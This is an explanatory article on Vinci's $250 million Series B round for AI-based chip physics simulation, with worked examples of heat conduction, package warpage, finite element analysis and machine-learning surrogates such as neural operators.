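# Vinci's $250 million funding round and its AI physics simulation for chip design

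## The October 2026 funding round and the company

Vinci is a software company in Palo Alto, California. Its product uses artificial intelligence to predict how chips and other hardware will heat up and bend before anyone builds them. On 6 October 2026 the company announced that it had raised $250 million in a Series B round at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Three investors led the round: Advent, a private equity firm; Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company; and Xora Innovation, a venture capital firm that Temasek backs. According to the company's announcement, AMD Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD, also invested, as did the venture firms Eclipse, Khosla Ventures and Madrona and some investors whom Vinci did not name. Most of the announcement appears in Simplify's *Vinci4d*, a profile on a jobs site.

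Chief executive Hardik Kabaria told Reuters that Vinci will spend the money on computing power, new staff and more simulation products (Dina, 2026, *Chip simulation startup Vinci raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation*). Growth is the priority for now, Kabaria said, and the next target is to go from two pilot deployments (trials inside a customer's organisation) to 20. The new products are meant to cover more kinds of physics, such as vibration and electromagnetics, and more kinds of hardware, including vehicles, aircraft and satellites. Vinci also plans software that recommends design changes and, in the long run, software that drafts new designs from an engineer's description.

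### What Vinci sells

Physics simulation means computing how a design will behave from the equations of physics before it is built. In *Vinci*, a June 2026 interview with Chowdhry, Kabaria said typical questions include whether a device will get hot enough to shut down and whether a package will warp under heat. A chip package is the assembly that holds one or more chips and connects them to power, cooling and the circuit board. Gayton (2026) explained in *Physics AI accelerates chip design with Vinci* that makers of AI accelerators now combine several chips and their memory in one package, which makes the physical behaviour harder to predict. Heat from one part reaches its neighbours, and materials that expand by different amounts pull against each other until the whole assembly bends, which engineers call warpage. Warpage is much cheaper to fix in a drawing than in a finished part.

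A solver is a program that solves the equations numerically, to a stated tolerance. Engineers need one because no simple formula gives the temperature at every point inside a structure as intricate as a package. According to *The Physics Problem Nobody Solved for 60 Years*, a write-up of a podcast with Kabaria, they have had simulation software since the 1950s and 60s, and they trust it. Kabaria told Chowdhry that in most organisations a few experts manage the tools, set up the models and interpret the results, which protects rigour but creates a queue. *Simulation gets faster with Vinci4D’s physics-driven AI* (Albertson, 2026) reports that engineers who use Vinci's software can run simulations about a day after a design change, rather than about two weeks after.

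Vinci attributes the difference to what it calls a foundation model for physics. A foundation model is a large AI model trained once on broad data and then applied to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Vinci uses the term for one pre-trained model that works on many designs and conditions without retraining. Kabaria told Albertson that the team took the physics equations, trained an AI model itself and packaged the model in software that works "out of the box". The model runs together with a physics kernel, which is code that does the physical calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Vinci advertises speeds up to 1,000 times those of conventional tools. It calls the whole approach Continuous Physics Reasoning, meaning that simulation results are available throughout the design work instead of at separate checkpoints.

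A chip company's unreleased designs are among its most valuable property, and few would send them to a startup to train a model. So Vinci trains on its own data and installs its software behind the customer's firewall, where the design files stay. Dinesh Panneerselvam, Vinci's head of technical solutions, explained this to the video studio theCUBE in the interview that Gayton wrote up. The software reads the design files as they are, with very little manual input.

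The files come from electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it. Vinci therefore depends on their software, but it also competes with Cadence and Synopsys, which offer their own AI-based simulation tools. When Vinci made its public debut in December 2025, Phil Inagaki, Xora's chief investment officer, expected its platform to move from simulation into helping with design itself, across many kinds of hardware, and so to expand what people had thought of as the EDA market.

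### How much of the company $250 million bought

Startups usually sell shares in rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. Simplify describes Series B as money for startups that have proven their business model and want to expand quickly, often into new markets or products. In each round the company and its investors agree on a price per share. The valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares.

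A pre-money valuation is the company's value before it receives the new investment, and a post-money valuation is that value plus the amount raised. The new investors' stake is the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation. For Vinci, the stakes under the two readings of "$1.5 billion" are as follows:

| If $1.5 billion is | Value before the round | Value after the round | Stake that $250 million buys |
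|---|---|---|---|
| post-money | $1.25 billion | $1.5 billion | 250 ÷ 1,500 = 16.7% |
| pre-money | $1.5 billion | $1.75 billion | 250 ÷ 1,750 = 14.3% |

Vinci has not said whether the $1.5 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. Its announcement uses only the phrase "valuing the company at $1.5 billion", and neither Dina nor Bipsiq's *Vinci Raises $250 Million in Series B at $1.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) specifies which it is. By contrast, Hark, an AI lab also backed by AMD Ventures, specified a $6 billion post-money valuation when it announced its Series A of over $700 million.

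Vinci's $1.5 billion valuation seems more likely to be post-money, meaning that it includes the $250 million investors have just paid in. If it excluded that money, the company could truthfully have announced $1.75 billion, and startups usually announce the larger number. This is a guess based on common practice, and the difference matters to anyone comparing prices. Investors valued the existing business at $1.25 billion if the figure is post-money, or at $1.5 billion, a fifth more, if it is pre-money.

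Either percentage is the combined stake of everyone who bought shares in the round. Vinci has not published how that stake is divided among them. The $1.5 billion valuation applies the price of the newest shares to all the others, and does not mean that anyone offered that much for the whole company. Investors in venture rounds usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees get anything if the company later sells for a low price. Ordinary shares lack that protection and are worth somewhat less, so this kind of valuation tends to overstate the company's worth.

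### The investors

Two of the three lead investors, Xora and Temasek, are closely linked. Xora describes itself as an early-stage AI and deep tech venture firm backed by Temasek. Temasek described a closer tie in 2023, calling Xora an investing platform "of Temasek" and placing it under its Emerging Technologies team. Xora also led Vinci's Series A. When Kabaria listed that round's backers for Chowdhry, the two names appeared together as "Xora Innovation/Temasek".

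An investor who already owns part of a company gains on paper when the next round values it highly, so a high price from that investor is weaker evidence of the company's value than the same price from an outsider. But existing investors also know the company better, so their decision to put in more money counts for something. Xora already owned part of Vinci, and Temasek did indirectly, which left Advent as the only outsider among the three lead investors.

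Advent is an unusual new investor for Vinci, because private equity firms mostly buy established businesses and Vinci was three years old. But Advent has made similar investments. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) represented it in funding rounds for Saronic, which builds autonomous boats, and for the defence company Shield AI, both part of a commitment to invest up to $1 billion in newer defence companies. Alek Ferro, a technology investor at Advent, explained the Vinci investment in the announcement by saying that physical systems are growing far more complex and that the computing tools engineers use to understand them have not kept up. Temasek evidently holds a similar view of the field, since four months earlier it had led a $300 million round for PhysicsX, a London company that also develops AI models for engineering, as Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Backs $2.4 Billion Startup Building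 AI for Manufacturing* (2026) reported.

Madrona and AMD Ventures are also new investors. Vinci's announcement does not list them with Eclipse and Khosla Ventures as existing investors. Temasek is new only in that it now invests under its own name.

AMD's interest is more than financial, because it designs the kind of chip that Vinci's software analyses and makes GPUs on which the software runs. Kabaria told Chowdhry that Vinci ran a study of a two-chip package for one of the largest semiconductor companies on AMD's Instinct MI300X processors, at about 30 minutes per configuration. If simulation moves onto GPUs, AMD can sell GPUs for it. Its investment is still a good sign for Vinci, because AMD's engineers are well placed to judge a tool like this, but AMD had more reasons to invest than a purely financial investor would. Brian Amick, a senior vice president at AMD, commented in the announcement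 on fast simulation in general, saying that it lets engineering teams compare trade-offs earlier, while there is still time to act on them.

### The company since 2023

Kabaria and Sarah Osentoski founded Vinci, whose corporate name is Vinci4D Inc., in 2023. Kabaria's doctoral work at Stanford was on automating meshing, the step in which a simulation program divides a shape into small pieces for a solver to work on. Meshing a complicated real object used to take a lot of skilled handwork. Kabaria then worked at Carbon, a 3D-printing company, on projects for Ford and the bicycle maker Specialized. Kabaria told Chowdhry that working there led to Vinci, because it showed how simulation slows engineers down as products grow more complex.

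Osentoski, the chief technology officer, had led robotics and AI teams at Bosch, Mayfield Robotics and Iron Ox, according to *The ChatGPT for Physics*, a post by Eclipse, the firm that led Vinci's seed round. The founders' skills fit the product closely, since Osentoski knew how to train large models and get autonomous systems out of the laboratory, and the other founder knew how to prepare a design for a solver without human help. They hired from Carbon, NASA, Tesla, Nvidia and elsewhere.

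According to *The Physics Problem Nobody Solved for 60 Years*, Kabaria decided to start with heat simulation for the semiconductor industry before the company had a name. Avoiding a tool that worked only for that use was harder. Kabaria told Chowdhry that a key part of the system's architecture came together in late 2024, on a flight back from Singapore with Osentoski. From then on, the founders thought they had something that could work for other designs, industries and kinds of physics.

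Vinci worked without publicity for more than two years. It closed its Series A in September 2025 and unveiled its product on 2 December 2025, when it announced $46 million in total funding from its seed round and Series A. A MarketScreener item listed by Simplify gave a lower figure of $36 million at the time. That was most likely the Series A alone, which would make the seed round about $10 million. The Series B in October 2026 brought the total to $296 million and accounts for about 84% of it.

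On 24 February 2026, Vinci added a second kind of physics with a product that predicts stress and warpage. Like the heat product, it uses the same pre-trained model for every customer. In the June interview, Kabaria still described two capabilities, simulating heat conduction through solid materials and the bending that heat causes. The October announcement adds a third, simulating convective fluid behaviour, the way moving air or liquid carries heat away.

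Vinci had about 70 people when the round closed, so the new money comes to roughly $3.6 million per person. That is far more than a software company of that size needs for salaries, which helps explain why Kabaria listed computing power among the things to buy.

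## How engineers compute heat and bending in a chip package

### Why heat limits AI chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and AI chips use more with each generation. Nvidia originally announced 1.8 kilowatts for each of its Rubin processors, the 2026 generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, relying on an analyst's report, reports that Nvidia has since raised the figure to 2.3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. It gives about 1.7 kilowatts for AMD's rival MI455X. Rubin servers use only liquid cooling. In NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Richard Whitmore, who runs the cooling supplier Motivair, said that liquid became mandatory once the watts per chip passed a certain level.

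The concentration of heat matters as much as the total. If 2.3 kilowatts were spread evenly across two chips of 858 square millimetres each, the largest size that standard chipmaking machines can print, every square millimetre would carry about 1.3 watts. Real chips heat unevenly, and the worst hot spots exceed 10 watts per square millimetre, according to *A review of simulation, measurement techniques, and development in chip thermal design* (Zhou, Zhou and Yue, 2026). Transistors also leak more current as they warm up, which produces more heat.

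Stacking chips makes their heat harder to remove. In an AI accelerator's package, the memory chips are usually stacked beside the processor. Barua, Udoy and Aziz (2026) explain in *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* that the inner memory chips are in the worst position, because they have other chips above and below them and the processor heats them through a shared base. Memory also tolerates less heat than the processor. If a manufacturer stacks one processor chip on another, heat from the lower chip has to pass through the upper one, including its wiring layer, to reach the cooler.

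### The heat equation

Heat flows from hot to cold. The flow is proportional to how steeply the temperature changes and to how well the material conducts. Once temperatures have settled, the heat leaving any small region must equal the heat entering it plus the heat produced inside it. Together these two facts give the steady heat conduction equation:

∇·(k∇T) + Q = 0

- T is the temperature at each point.
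- ∇T is the temperature gradient, meaning the direction in which temperature rises fastest and how steep the rise is.
- k is the thermal conductivity of the material at that point, in watts per metre per kelvin (W/mK).
- Q is the heat produced per unit of volume. Engineers take it from a power map of the chip.
- ∇· is the divergence, the net amount flowing out of a point. Heat flows against the gradient, so the first term counts heat flowing in.

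If temperatures are still changing, the right-hand side is the material's density times its heat capacity times the rate of temperature change, instead of zero. Either way, the equation needs boundary conditions, which describe what happens at the surfaces. At a cooled surface, for example, the heat leaving each square metre is h(T − T₀), where T₀ is the coolant's temperature and h measures how well the coolant absorbs heat.

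When heat flows straight through flat layers that produce none, the equation simplifies to ΔT = qL/k, where ΔT is the temperature difference across a layer, q is the heat flow per area, L is the layer's thickness and k is its conductivity. For example, the top chip of a stack might receive 1 watt per square millimetre (a million watts per square metre) from below. The heat crosses 10 microns of silicon dioxide, the glassy insulator around a chip's wires, and then 0.775 millimetres of silicon, the thickness of a standard wafer. It leaves through a cooled surface with h = 100,000 watts per square metre per kelvin.

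| Part of the path | Calculation | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|
| Oxide, 10 microns, k = 1.4 W/mK | 1,000,000 × 0.00001 ÷ 1.4 | 7.1 K |
| Silicon, 0.775 mm, k = 130 W/mK | 1,000,000 × 0.000775 ÷ 130 | 6.0 K |
| Cooled surface | 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 | 10.0 K |

The bottom of the chip ends up 23.1 K hotter than the coolant. The oxide makes up little more than 1% of the thickness but causes nearly a third of the temperature rise, because silicon conducts heat about 93 times better. An engineer who left out the oxide would badly underestimate the temperature rise.

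The boundary between two materials also resists heat flow, which causes a temperature drop across it. *Mechanistic Insight into BEOL Thermal Transport via Optical Metrology and Multiphysics Simulation* (2025) considers boundaries between copper and insulator that pass 5 to 50 million watts per square metre for each kelvin of temperature difference. At the heat flow in the table, the temperature drops by 0.02 to 0.2 K at each boundary, and a chip's wiring has many of these boundaries.

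Flat layers conduct heat much as electrical resistors in series conduct current, so engineers use resistor networks for quick estimates early in a design. A small hot spot is harder to model because its heat spreads sideways as well as upwards. The amount of sideways spread depends on everything around the spot, and no simple formula gives it for a real package.

### Why packages bend

Materials expand when they warm and shrink when they cool. The change in length is αLΔT, where L is the length, ΔT is the change in temperature and α is the coefficient of thermal expansion. The coefficient is about 2.6 parts per million per kelvin for silicon and about 15 for a typical package substrate, the small circuit board under the chip.

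Manufacturers solder the chip to the substrate at more than 200 °C and then let them cool. As they cool by 200 K, the silicon shrinks by 0.052% and the substrate by 0.300%. The difference is 0.248%, or about an eighth of a millimetre across a package 50 millimetres wide. The solder holds the two surfaces together, so the difference in shrinkage bends the pair, like the two-metal strip in an old thermostat. The substrate lies underneath and shrinks more, so it pulls the edges down and the package forms a shallow dome.

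The engineer Stephen Timoshenko published a formula for this kind of bending in 1925. In the form that *Morphing of Geometric Composites via Residual Swelling* (2015) gives, it reads:

κh = 6Δε(1 + m)² ÷ [3(1 + m)² + (1 + mn)(m² + 1/(mn))]

Here κ is the curvature (one divided by the radius of the bend), h is the total thickness, and Δε is the difference in thermal strain, 0.00248 in this case. The ratio of the two layers' thicknesses is m, and the ratio of their stiffnesses is n. For layers of equal thickness and stiffness, m and n are both 1 and the formula simplifies to κ = 1.5Δε/h.

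*WarPGNN* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists a typical chip as 0.875 millimetres thick with a stiffness of 169 gigapascals, and its substrate as 1.81 millimetres thick with a stiffness of 20 gigapascals. These values change the factor in the formula only from 1.5 to 1.46. *Non-linear temperature-dependent curvature of a Phase Change Composite Bimorph beam* (2017) notes that Timoshenko had already noticed that curvature depends little on relative stiffness. The total thickness is 2.685 millimetres, so the curvature is 1.46 × 0.00248 ÷ 2.685, or 0.00135 per millimetre, which corresponds to a bend radius of about 74 centimetres.

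Even a slight curve with a radius of 74 centimetres can matter, because solder joints are small. The height of the dome is roughly κW²/8, where W is the width. A joined pair 25 millimetres wide rises by about 105 microns, and one 50 millimetres wide by about 420. For comparison, *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* (2025) sets a limit of 150 microns. Doubling the width quadruples the height, which is a large part of why warpage has become a worse problem as AI packages have grown.

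Timoshenko's formula is for a narrow strip. A plate bends in both directions at once, which makes each layer effectively stiffer, but with these materials this raises the factor only to about 1.48. The formula's simplified structure is a bigger limitation. A real package has several chips with gaps between them, a soft filler underneath, uneven temperatures and often a metal lid. *ATMPlace* (2025) reports that two-layer and three-layer formulas lose accuracy on such packages.

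The general calculation starts from stress, the force per area inside the material. In one direction, stress is σ = E(ε − αΔT), where E is the stiffness and ε is the actual strain, the fraction by which the material has stretched or shrunk. A part that can expand freely has no stress. If something held the substrate at the silicon's length during the 200 K drop, the stress would be 20 gigapascals × 0.00248, or about 50 megapascals. Engineers use the temperatures from the heat calculation and the requirement that forces balance at every point to solve for the movement of each point. They report the warpage as the height difference between the highest and lowest points of the bent surface.

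### Finite element analysis, step by step

The standard way to compute both heat and bending is finite element analysis (FEA). It divides a shape into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, and assumes that the temperature or movement varies in a simple way across each one. The program then only has to find values at the corners of the elements. Each unknown value is called a degree of freedom. A heat simulation has one per corner, the temperature, and a bending simulation has three, because a corner can move in three directions. Most commercial programs for simulating heat in chips use FEA, according to *ATSim3D* (2026).

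Engineers start by importing the chip's layout file. *Transient Multiscale Workflow for Thermal Analysis of 3DHI Chip Stack* (Elahi, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual formats, GDSII and OASIS, as collections of flat shapes sorted by layer. Engineers must turn these shapes into a solid model before they can simulate it. In *A Multiscale Workflow for Thermal Analysis of 3DI Chip Stacks*, Bloomfield, Wasti and colleagues (2026) took each layer's thickness and material from a separate spreadsheet that they converted by hand. Their program then raised every flat shape to its proper height and filled the gaps with insulator.

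Next the engineer simplifies the geometry by closing small gaps and overlaps in the model, removing details that will not affect the answer and deciding which wiring to replace with a uniform block. The engineer has to judge which details matter before seeing any results.

The engineer then divides the model into a mesh of elements, which should be small where the temperature changes quickly and can be large elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled a column of chip 100 microns square with 12,537 elements. They put 5,105 of them in a wiring layer 4.3 microns thick, although the silicon above it was 180 times thicker. Elements that are too stretched or folded spoil the solution, so the engineer inspects the mesh and often has to redo parts of it.

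The model then needs material properties and boundary conditions. For heat, these are the conductivities, the power map and the cooling. For bending, they are the stiffnesses, the expansion coefficients and the change in temperature, plus just enough fixed points to stop the package drifting or rotating as a whole. Barua and colleagues warn that very thin films conduct heat worse than thick pieces of the same material, so a model that uses handbook values underestimates hot-spot temperatures.

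From here the computer does most of the work. It writes a small set of equations for each element and adds them into one large set, a step that engineers call assembly. The three-part stack from the earlier table is small enough to do by hand. Per square millimetre, the oxide passes 0.14 watts for each kelvin of difference, the silicon 0.168 and the cooled surface 0.1. Call the temperatures above the coolant T₁ at the bottom of the oxide, T₂ where oxide meets silicon and T₃ at the top. Heat must balance at each of these points:

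0.14T₁ − 0.14T₂ = 1

−0.14T₁ + 0.308T₂ − 0.168T₃ = 0

−0.168T₂ + 0.268T₃ = 0

The 0.308 is the sum of 0.14 and 0.168, because the middle point touches both layers. The solution is T₃ = 10, T₂ = 16 and T₁ = 23.1, the same as before. This model has three degrees of freedom, while a real one may have hundreds of millions. Each equation still involves only a point and its neighbours, and solvers take advantage of that.

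Finally, the engineer checks the result. The heat leaving the model should equal the heat put in, and a finer mesh should give nearly the same answer. A simple case with a known formula can test the program itself. *Through-thickness coupling of diffusion and viscoelastic relaxation in the transient bending* (2026) compared finite element results with Timoshenko's formula at 15 thickness ratios from 0.005 to 50, and the two agreed within 0.5%. Comparing the result with measurements also tests the physical assumptions. Zhou and colleagues describe a simulation of stacked memory whose temperatures stayed within 5% of those measured by an infrared camera, given the same power and cooling.

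Engineers spend most of their time on the steps before assembly. In *A Survey of AI Methods for Geometry Preparation and Mesh Generation*, Owen, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe turning a 3D model into a usable mesh as one of the most time-consuming parts of simulation. Engineers identify parts, simplify shapes, choose mesh settings and check quality, often repeating the same decisions for similar models. A small design change can greatly alter the mesh.

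Foulk, Crane and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, reported how long each step took in analysing one mechanical component in *A Solid Mechanics Tetrahedral Workflow for 100X Reduction from Design to Analysis* (2018). Cleaning up the geometry took two weeks, meshing six months and setting up the analysis another two weeks. The computer then ran for one week, about 3% of the total. The example is extreme, because the team used it to argue for a better method and the mesh consisted of brick-shaped elements, which are hard to fit to complicated shapes. Tetrahedral elements, which have four faces, are much easier to generate automatically, and the team aimed to mesh a component in a day. For chip packages, the computer's share of the time grows quickly with the amount of detail the engineer keeps.

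### What full detail costs

A package 100 millimetres on a side is 100,000 microns across, so dividing a single layer into 1-micron squares gives 100,000 × 100,000, or 10 billion, cells. Storing one temperature per cell takes 80 gigabytes at the usual 8 bytes per number. In a mesh of bricks, the temperature equation for each corner has one number for that corner and one for each of its 26 neighbours, so storing all the equations takes about 270 billion numbers, or 2.2 terabytes. Bending has three unknowns per corner, which requires nine times as many numbers, or about 19 terabytes. Some solvers save memory by recomputing these numbers whenever they need them, but this takes extra calculation.

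All of that is for one layer. The patch of chip that Bloomfield and colleagues modelled had 11 levels of metal within 4.3 microns of height, and a cell 1 micron wide is still too coarse for the finest wires. Halving the cell width in all three directions gives eight times as many cells. In *CEO Interview with Dr. Hardik Kabaria of Vinci* (Nenni, 2026), Kabaria described features of a few nanometres on substrates centimetres across. Elahi and colleagues consider a fully detailed simulation of a modern package impractical even on the largest supercomputers. According to Zhou and colleagues, a model with hundreds of millions of elements can already take days or weeks to run if it tracks temperatures over time.

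Using a mesh with elements of different sizes avoids much of this computation in the thick, plain parts of a package, but it does not help with the wiring, which has fine detail nearly everywhere.

### Averaging the wiring

Engineers usually model fine wiring as a uniform block that conducts heat about as well as the wires and insulator together. The simplest way to choose the block's conductivity is a rule of mixtures, a formula based on the share of each material. The result depends heavily on how the materials are arranged. For example, a block might be half aluminium, at 174 W/mK, and half oxide, at 1.07 W/mK. If heat flows along strips of the two materials, the metal carries nearly all of it and the average conductivity is (174 + 1.07) ÷ 2, or about 87.5 W/mK. If the heat has to cross alternating layers, all of it must pass through oxide and the average is 2 ÷ (1/174 + 1/1.07), or about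 2.1 W/mK, lower by a factor of 41.

Chip wiring combines elements of both arrangements. Wires run sideways in long lines, while heat moving upward depends on vias, the small metal posts that connect one level to the next. *Mechanistic Insight into BEOL Thermal Transport via Optical Metrology and Multiphysics Simulation* compares layouts with vias stacked directly above one another to layouts with staggered, disconnected vias. The measured vertical conductivity, 0.65 W/mK, was closest to the value for the staggered layout. Although the layer contains copper, this is less than half the value for plain oxide in the worked example, partly because advanced chips use insulators that conduct heat worse than oxide. Ten microns of such wiring would add about 15 K at a heat flux of 1 watt per square millimetre.

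A better method is to compute the average from the layout. The program simulates heat flow in each direction through a small sample of the real wiring, then gives the uniform block a separate conductivity for each direction. Bloomfield and colleagues did this for 5,105 samples, each 2 microns square, so the block's properties varied with the wiring from place to place. Many studies use simpler models. *Predictive Structure to Thermal Conductivity Modeling Framework for BEOL Interconnect Stacks* (2026) lists earlier work that modelled only the lowest metal layer in detail or gave the wiring one fixed value.

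Even careful averaging can produce large errors. Elahi and colleagues modelled a patch of wiring 50 microns square both in full detail and with averaged blocks, using the heat flow and cooling from the worked example. The temperature difference across the wiring was 2.97 K in the detailed model but only 1.37 to 1.79 K in the averaged ones, which is 40 to 54% too low. Elahi and colleagues report these errors as 0.38 to 0.51% because they divide them by the absolute temperature, about 313 K. Those smaller percentages fairly measure how well the averaged models predict the patch's temperature, but they are a poor guide to how well the models represent the wiring.

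A likely cause is that the team fixed the temperature everywhere on each sample's surface. This lets heat reach the metal more easily than in the real layout, so the sample seems to conduct better. The effect is smaller in larger samples, and the largest ones gave the smallest error. Size also affected the result when the team cut two samples at the same spot, with a vertical conductivity of 4.65 W/mK for the sample 5 microns wide and 3.18 W/mK for the one 10 microns wide.

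An error of 1.2 to 1.6 K is tolerable if the engineer wants the average temperature of a chip. Under a hot spot with ten times the heat flow, the error could approach 12 to 16 K, though heat spreading sideways would reduce it. A stack may also have several wiring layers for the heat to cross. Bloomfield and colleagues studied a patch where about an eighth of the worked example's heat flow entered through four small contacts. Temperatures under the wiring varied by only a third of a degree, and the wiring's uneven structure made no noticeable difference above it.

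Averaging also assumes that the temperature changes at a steady rate across each sample, so the samples should be much smaller than the elements that use them. Very small hot spots and long structures break that assumption. Elahi and colleagues' test chip had aluminium power lines 1.6 microns wide that crossed the whole chip and could carry heat a long way. The small samples largely missed these lines, so the team suggested putting them directly into the large model, since their shape is simple.

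Modeling a substrate as a single uniform block can miss its bending entirely. If a substrate has more copper near its top than near its bottom, the two halves expand by different amounts and it warps by itself, like the two-layer plate. A uniform block that cools evenly only shrinks. According to Vinci, its warpage product does not rely on rules of mixtures and derives "effective material behavior directly from real geometry". Engineers use "effective" to mean averaged, so the software probably still averages some of the fine structure, but it bases those averages on the actual layout.

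## What a foundation model for physics is

A numerical solver starts every job from scratch, so an engineer who has already simulated a thousand packages waits as long for the next one as for the first, even if only one layer has changed. Machine-learning models instead do most of the computing in advance, during training, so each new answer is quick. A foundation model for physics is the broadest model of this kind. People use the term loosely, and it is easiest to understand by comparing it with four other terms.

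| Kind of program | Training material | What goes in → what comes out | On a design unlike earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical solver | None; it contains the equations | Shape, materials, heat sources and boundary conditions → values at every mesh point | Works as usual, at full cost |
| Surrogate model | Past simulations of similar designs | Design settings or a layout → a temperature or warpage map | Can be wrong without warning; usually needs new simulations and retraining |
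| Physics-informed neural network | The equations of one problem | A position → the temperature there | Has to train again |
| Neural operator | Many solved examples | Whole fields, such as a power map → a whole temperature field | Tends to lose accuracy as designs depart from the examples |
| Foundation model for physics | A large, varied set of solved examples | Like a neural operator, but for many designs and sometimes several kinds of physics | Should still work, in some cases after brief extra training |

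One model can fit several of these terms because each describes a different aspect of it. "Surrogate" describes its role, standing in for a solver. "Physics-informed" describes how it learns, "neural operator" what it computes, and "foundation model" how widely it applies. For example, a neural operator that a company trains on its own packages is also a surrogate. Vinci's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) combines two of the terms, calling the company's model an "operator foundation model".

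Surrogates work best when new designs resemble old ones. *Artificial intelligence based warpage prediction model* describes an image-generating network trained to predict the warpage across a package's whole surface, which took less computing time than simulating it. Such a network learns how different layouts tend to bend, but it doesn't solve the equations that govern the bending. If a package contains an unfamiliar material, the network will still produce a plausible picture, even if the prediction is wrong.

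### Physics-informed neural networks

Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis set out this method in a 2019 paper in the *Journal of Computational Physics*. The network takes a position and returns the temperature there. The programmer does not need solved examples, because the network's score depends on how badly its temperatures violate the equations. That score is the loss function, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, θ, to make it as small as possible. For the steady heat equation, the loss function is:

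L(θ) = (1/N) Σ [∇·(k∇T_θ) + Q]² + (λ/P) Σ [k ∂T_θ/∂n + h(T_θ − T₀)]²

- T_θ is the temperature that the network predicts.
- The first sum runs over N points inside the object. A term is zero where heat balances.
- The second sum runs over P points on a cooled surface, where ∂T_θ/∂n is the slope of the temperature in the outward direction. A term is zero where the heat arriving from inside equals the heat the coolant removes.
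- λ sets how much the surface counts relative to the inside.

In one test, Raissi and colleagues gave the network a simple equation that produces shock waves, 100 known values at the edges, and 10,000 points at which to check the equation. Its answer was within about 0.07% of the exact one. *NVIDIA SimNet™* (2021) later applied the approach to turbulent flow in industrial problems without any simulation data.

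The trained network is the solution to one problem. A new power map changes Q, so training has to start again unless the programmer made power an input from the beginning. The method also suits chips poorly because, according to *Therm-FM* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026), their many different materials unbalance the loss function and make training slow and unstable.

The stack of oxide and silicon from the earlier worked example illustrates the imbalance. The conductivity k multiplies the temperature term, and the loss function squares the result. Silicon conducts about 93 times better than oxide, so the same error in the shape of the temperature curve counts about 8,600 times as much in silicon. Training would therefore tend to neglect the oxide, where nearly a third of the temperature rise occurs. Researchers can adjust the weights to compensate, and they still use the method for packages.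 *WarpagePINN* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage version of it to predict warpage.

### Neural operators

An ordinary function turns one number into another. An operator turns whole fields into other fields, as a solver does when it turns a map of materials and a map of power into a map of temperature. A neural operator learns that step from solved examples:

G: (k, Q, boundary conditions) → T

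Once trained, it computes the temperature field for a new input in a single pass, without solving any equations.

The best-known design is the Fourier neural operator, which Zongyi Li and colleagues at Caltech and Purdue introduced in 2020. Each layer splits the field into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longest waves by learned numbers, and turns the result back into a field. It then adds the result of a second calculation, done separately at each point. Because the learned numbers apply to waves rather than grid points, the same network can run on a finer grid than the one it trained on, though the finer grid cannot add physical detail that was missing from the training examples. Anima Anandkumar, one of the design's developers, argues in Caltech's *Extending AI Architectures to Address Continuous Scientific Problems* that a network covering continuous space represents the physical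 world more faithfully than one covering only a few points.

One of the original tests modeled water seeping through a porous material, which obeys the same steady equation as heat conduction in a chip, with permeability in place of conductivity. After training on 1,000 examples, the network had an error of about 1% on new cases. However, the permeability took only two values, one four times the other. The ratio of silicon's thermal conductivity to oxide's is more than 20 times larger than that fourfold ratio.

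Keeping only the longest waves also tends to blur fine detail, which is a problem for chips with many small hot spots. *Self-Attention to Operator Learning-based 3D-IC Thermal Simulation* (2025) adds two other kinds of network to the Fourier design, partly to recover local detail. The method starts with faster, less accurate simulations so that it needs fewer slow, accurate ones, and the paper reports that it runs 842 times as fast as finite element methods.

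### Pre-trained models and chip heat

Researchers usually think of a foundation model as a starting point. In the Simons Foundation's *These New AI Models Are Trained on Physics, Not Words*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who leads the Polymathic AI project, describes scientists adapting a trained model to their own data instead of building one from scratch. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* has a more ambitious goal, a model that developers train once and then use anywhere. Its model, GPhyT, is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations of several kinds of physics. GPhyT takes a few successive frames of a simulation and estimates how fast everything is changing, and a conventional numerical routine uses that rate to compute the next frame. This suits flows that develop over time, but an engineer who wants the final temperature of an unbuilt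 chip package has no earlier frames to give the model.

Therm-FM applies pre-training directly to chips. Huang and colleagues started with Poseidon, a model that others had trained on fluid flow. Heat conduction has the same mathematical form as the spreading of other quantities, so they expected some of what Poseidon had learned to carry over. They gave it new input and output layers and trained it further in two stages. The first stage used low-compute simulations in which uniform blocks replaced the fine vertical connections. The second used a small number of detailed finite element simulations to correct the errors the blocks introduced.

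They tested Therm-FM on standard examples with one, four and eight processor cores and on two industrial packages with 8 and 32 cores. Its mean error was up to 10.6 times lower than that of earlier learned models, and it beat the best earlier accuracy with less than a fifth of the training data. When the team moved it to a new chip, it needed only 10 to 30 simulations of that chip to match or beat, on several measures, models trained on the full data. The reference temperatures for the standard examples came from HotSpot, a simulator that uses a network of thermal resistors, so accuracy on those examples means agreement with another approximation.

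Each test used a fixed package structure. The model received the power map as input and learned the structure only indirectly, through the extra training. This is easier than it sounds because the temperature rise is proportional to the power as long as the conductivities stay constant. In the worked example, doubling the heat flow doubles the rise from 23.1 K to 46.2 K. The effects of separate heat sources also add up. For a chip with eight evenly heated cores, an engineer could simulate each core alone at 1 watt, then use weighted sums of the eight results to match the solver's answer for any combination of power levels.

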